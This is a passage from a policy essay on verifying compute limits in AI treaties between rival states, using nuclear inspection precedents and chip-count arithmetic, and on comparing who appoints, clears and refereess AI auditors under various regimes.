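Rival states distrust each other far more than a company and its auditor do. If two rival states agree not to train models above a certain size, and both train behind air gaps, each will suspect the other of cheating and the other's inspectors of spying. Amodei's September plan included coordination with China, and he has since welcomed a hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents. However, neither government can use a hotline to check whether the other's reports are true.

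Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on how to check sites that must keep secrets. A state declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure samples and compare them with the records. Seals and cameras then show whether anyone has moved the material between visits. The agency's newer agreements allow "managed access", which lets a state cover equipment or switch off screens to protect secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. An AI site could adopt this rule almost unchanged.

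The newer agreements exist because the older ones failed in Iraq, where the IAEA inspected declared sites while a secret weapons programme went on elsewhere until the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. Inspecting only declared data centres could likewise miss training done elsewhere.

Chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material, because nobody can train a large model without many of them. Weights are a poor equivalent, since anyone can copy them in hours and hide them on a disk. Inspectors would therefore need to know how many missing chips matter. If the limit is $10^{25}$ operations, and a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, one run takes

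$$\frac{10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400} \approx 290{,}000 \text{ chip-days}.$$

About 1,600 chips could do that in six months. A cluster of that size would fit in an ordinary building and might draw only 2 or 3 megawatts, so it would be hard to spot by satellite. At a limit ten times higher, the cheat would need 16,000 chips, which are harder to buy and power unnoticed. Better training methods will also let the same chips produce a stronger model each year, so the limit would have to fall over time.

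Inspectors also need instruments that both sides trust. The host fears that a foreign device will transmit secrets, and the inspector fears that a device built by the host will give false readings. In one method from nuclear research, the host builds ten identical devices, and the inspector picks one at random to install and takes the other nine apart. A host that rigged one device has a 90% chance of being caught. If it rigged two, the inspector is certain to take at least one apart. The method works only if taking a device apart reveals the tampering, and tampering is much harder to find in a modern chip than in a radiation detector.

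The instrument can also limit what the inspector learns. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that measured weapons plutonium inside a sealed system and showed only a red or green light. They never brought it into routine use. Cankaya's proposal applies the same idea to training. It would rerun samples of the work in an air-gapped room and release only an answer in an agreed form.

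| Measure | What it would establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chip counts, checked against serial numbers and sales records | The declared site has the chips its owner reported | Could start now, though records for older chips may be incomplete |
| Seals and cameras | Nobody moved or swapped chips between visits | The equipment exists, but it would need a trial in data centres that replace parts every day |
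| Satellite images and electricity readings | No very large undeclared site exists, and idle chips are idle | Usable now for large sites, weak for small ones |
| Replay of random segments in a jointly guarded room | The declared training took place as recorded | Works for fine-tuning small models. Nobody has shown it at the scale of a leading run |
| Recorders on the network cables | No undeclared jobs ran on the cluster | Draft designs |
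| Protected hardware that signs its results | A given program ran on given weights | A prototype exists for a small model, but the host's physical control of the chip is a serious weakness |
| Chips that log snapshots of the weights | Every chip's work fits a declared run | A paper design that needs chip makers to cooperate |
| Division of a site into compartments too small for frontier training | The site serves customers and does not train large models | Protocols proposed in 2026 |
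| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | The declared training took place, with no secrets revealed | About three years from a prototype, by its designers' estimate |

Two states that want an agreement soon could combine the first three measures and add replays as the method matures. They would have a fair chance of catching a large secret cluster or a large diversion of chips from a declared site. They could not rule out a smaller training run. They would have to decide whether an agreement with that gap is better than none. A treaty with a high limit is easier to verify but permits more dangerous models.

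### Who decides what under each approach

| Approach | Who appoints the auditor | Who clears them | What they may see | What becomes public | Who settles a dispute over redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The developer | The model's internals, its least restricted version and relevant training data, as appropriate | The evaluators' findings, within confidentiality duties | Nobody named |
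| Evaluation under the AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | The model and, if needed, source code | What the Commission can release without exposing secrets | The Commission, then the EU courts |
| California and New York | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | Whatever the developer allows | The safety framework, with cuts | Nobody in advance, though the state can sue |
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | Not defined | Nothing required | Nobody outside the company |
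| Anthropic's draft bill | Probably the developer, from a federal register | The Commerce Department registers them, with no reported rule on site clearance | Not settled, though Amodei favours employee-like access | No reported rule. Imminent risks go to the department | No reported procedure |
| METR's incident investigations | Not settled | Not settled | The models, transcripts, staff and training data | Basic facts first, fuller findings later | Not settled |
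| Secret government arrangement | The government | The government | Whatever officials and the company agree | Whatever officials choose | Officials, unless somebody sues |
| Inspection between rival states | Each state, or a joint body | The host can reject individual inspectors | Declared chips and sampled work | Whether each side complied | A joint commission |

The last column is the emptiest, and it may be the most important for an isolated site, because everything an auditor learns there has to pass the developer's exit check. If nobody has authority to settle a dispute, the developer can block disclosure by waiting. The United States already has an interagency panel that hears appeals over classified documents, and American courts can replace a secret document with an unclassified summary when a trial requires it. A rule on AI audits could name a similar referee, who would receive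 security clearance before the audit begins and have 30 days to decide a dispute. If the referee missed the deadline, the auditor could publish everything except the disputed passage, with a note stating the passage's length and the conclusion it supported.
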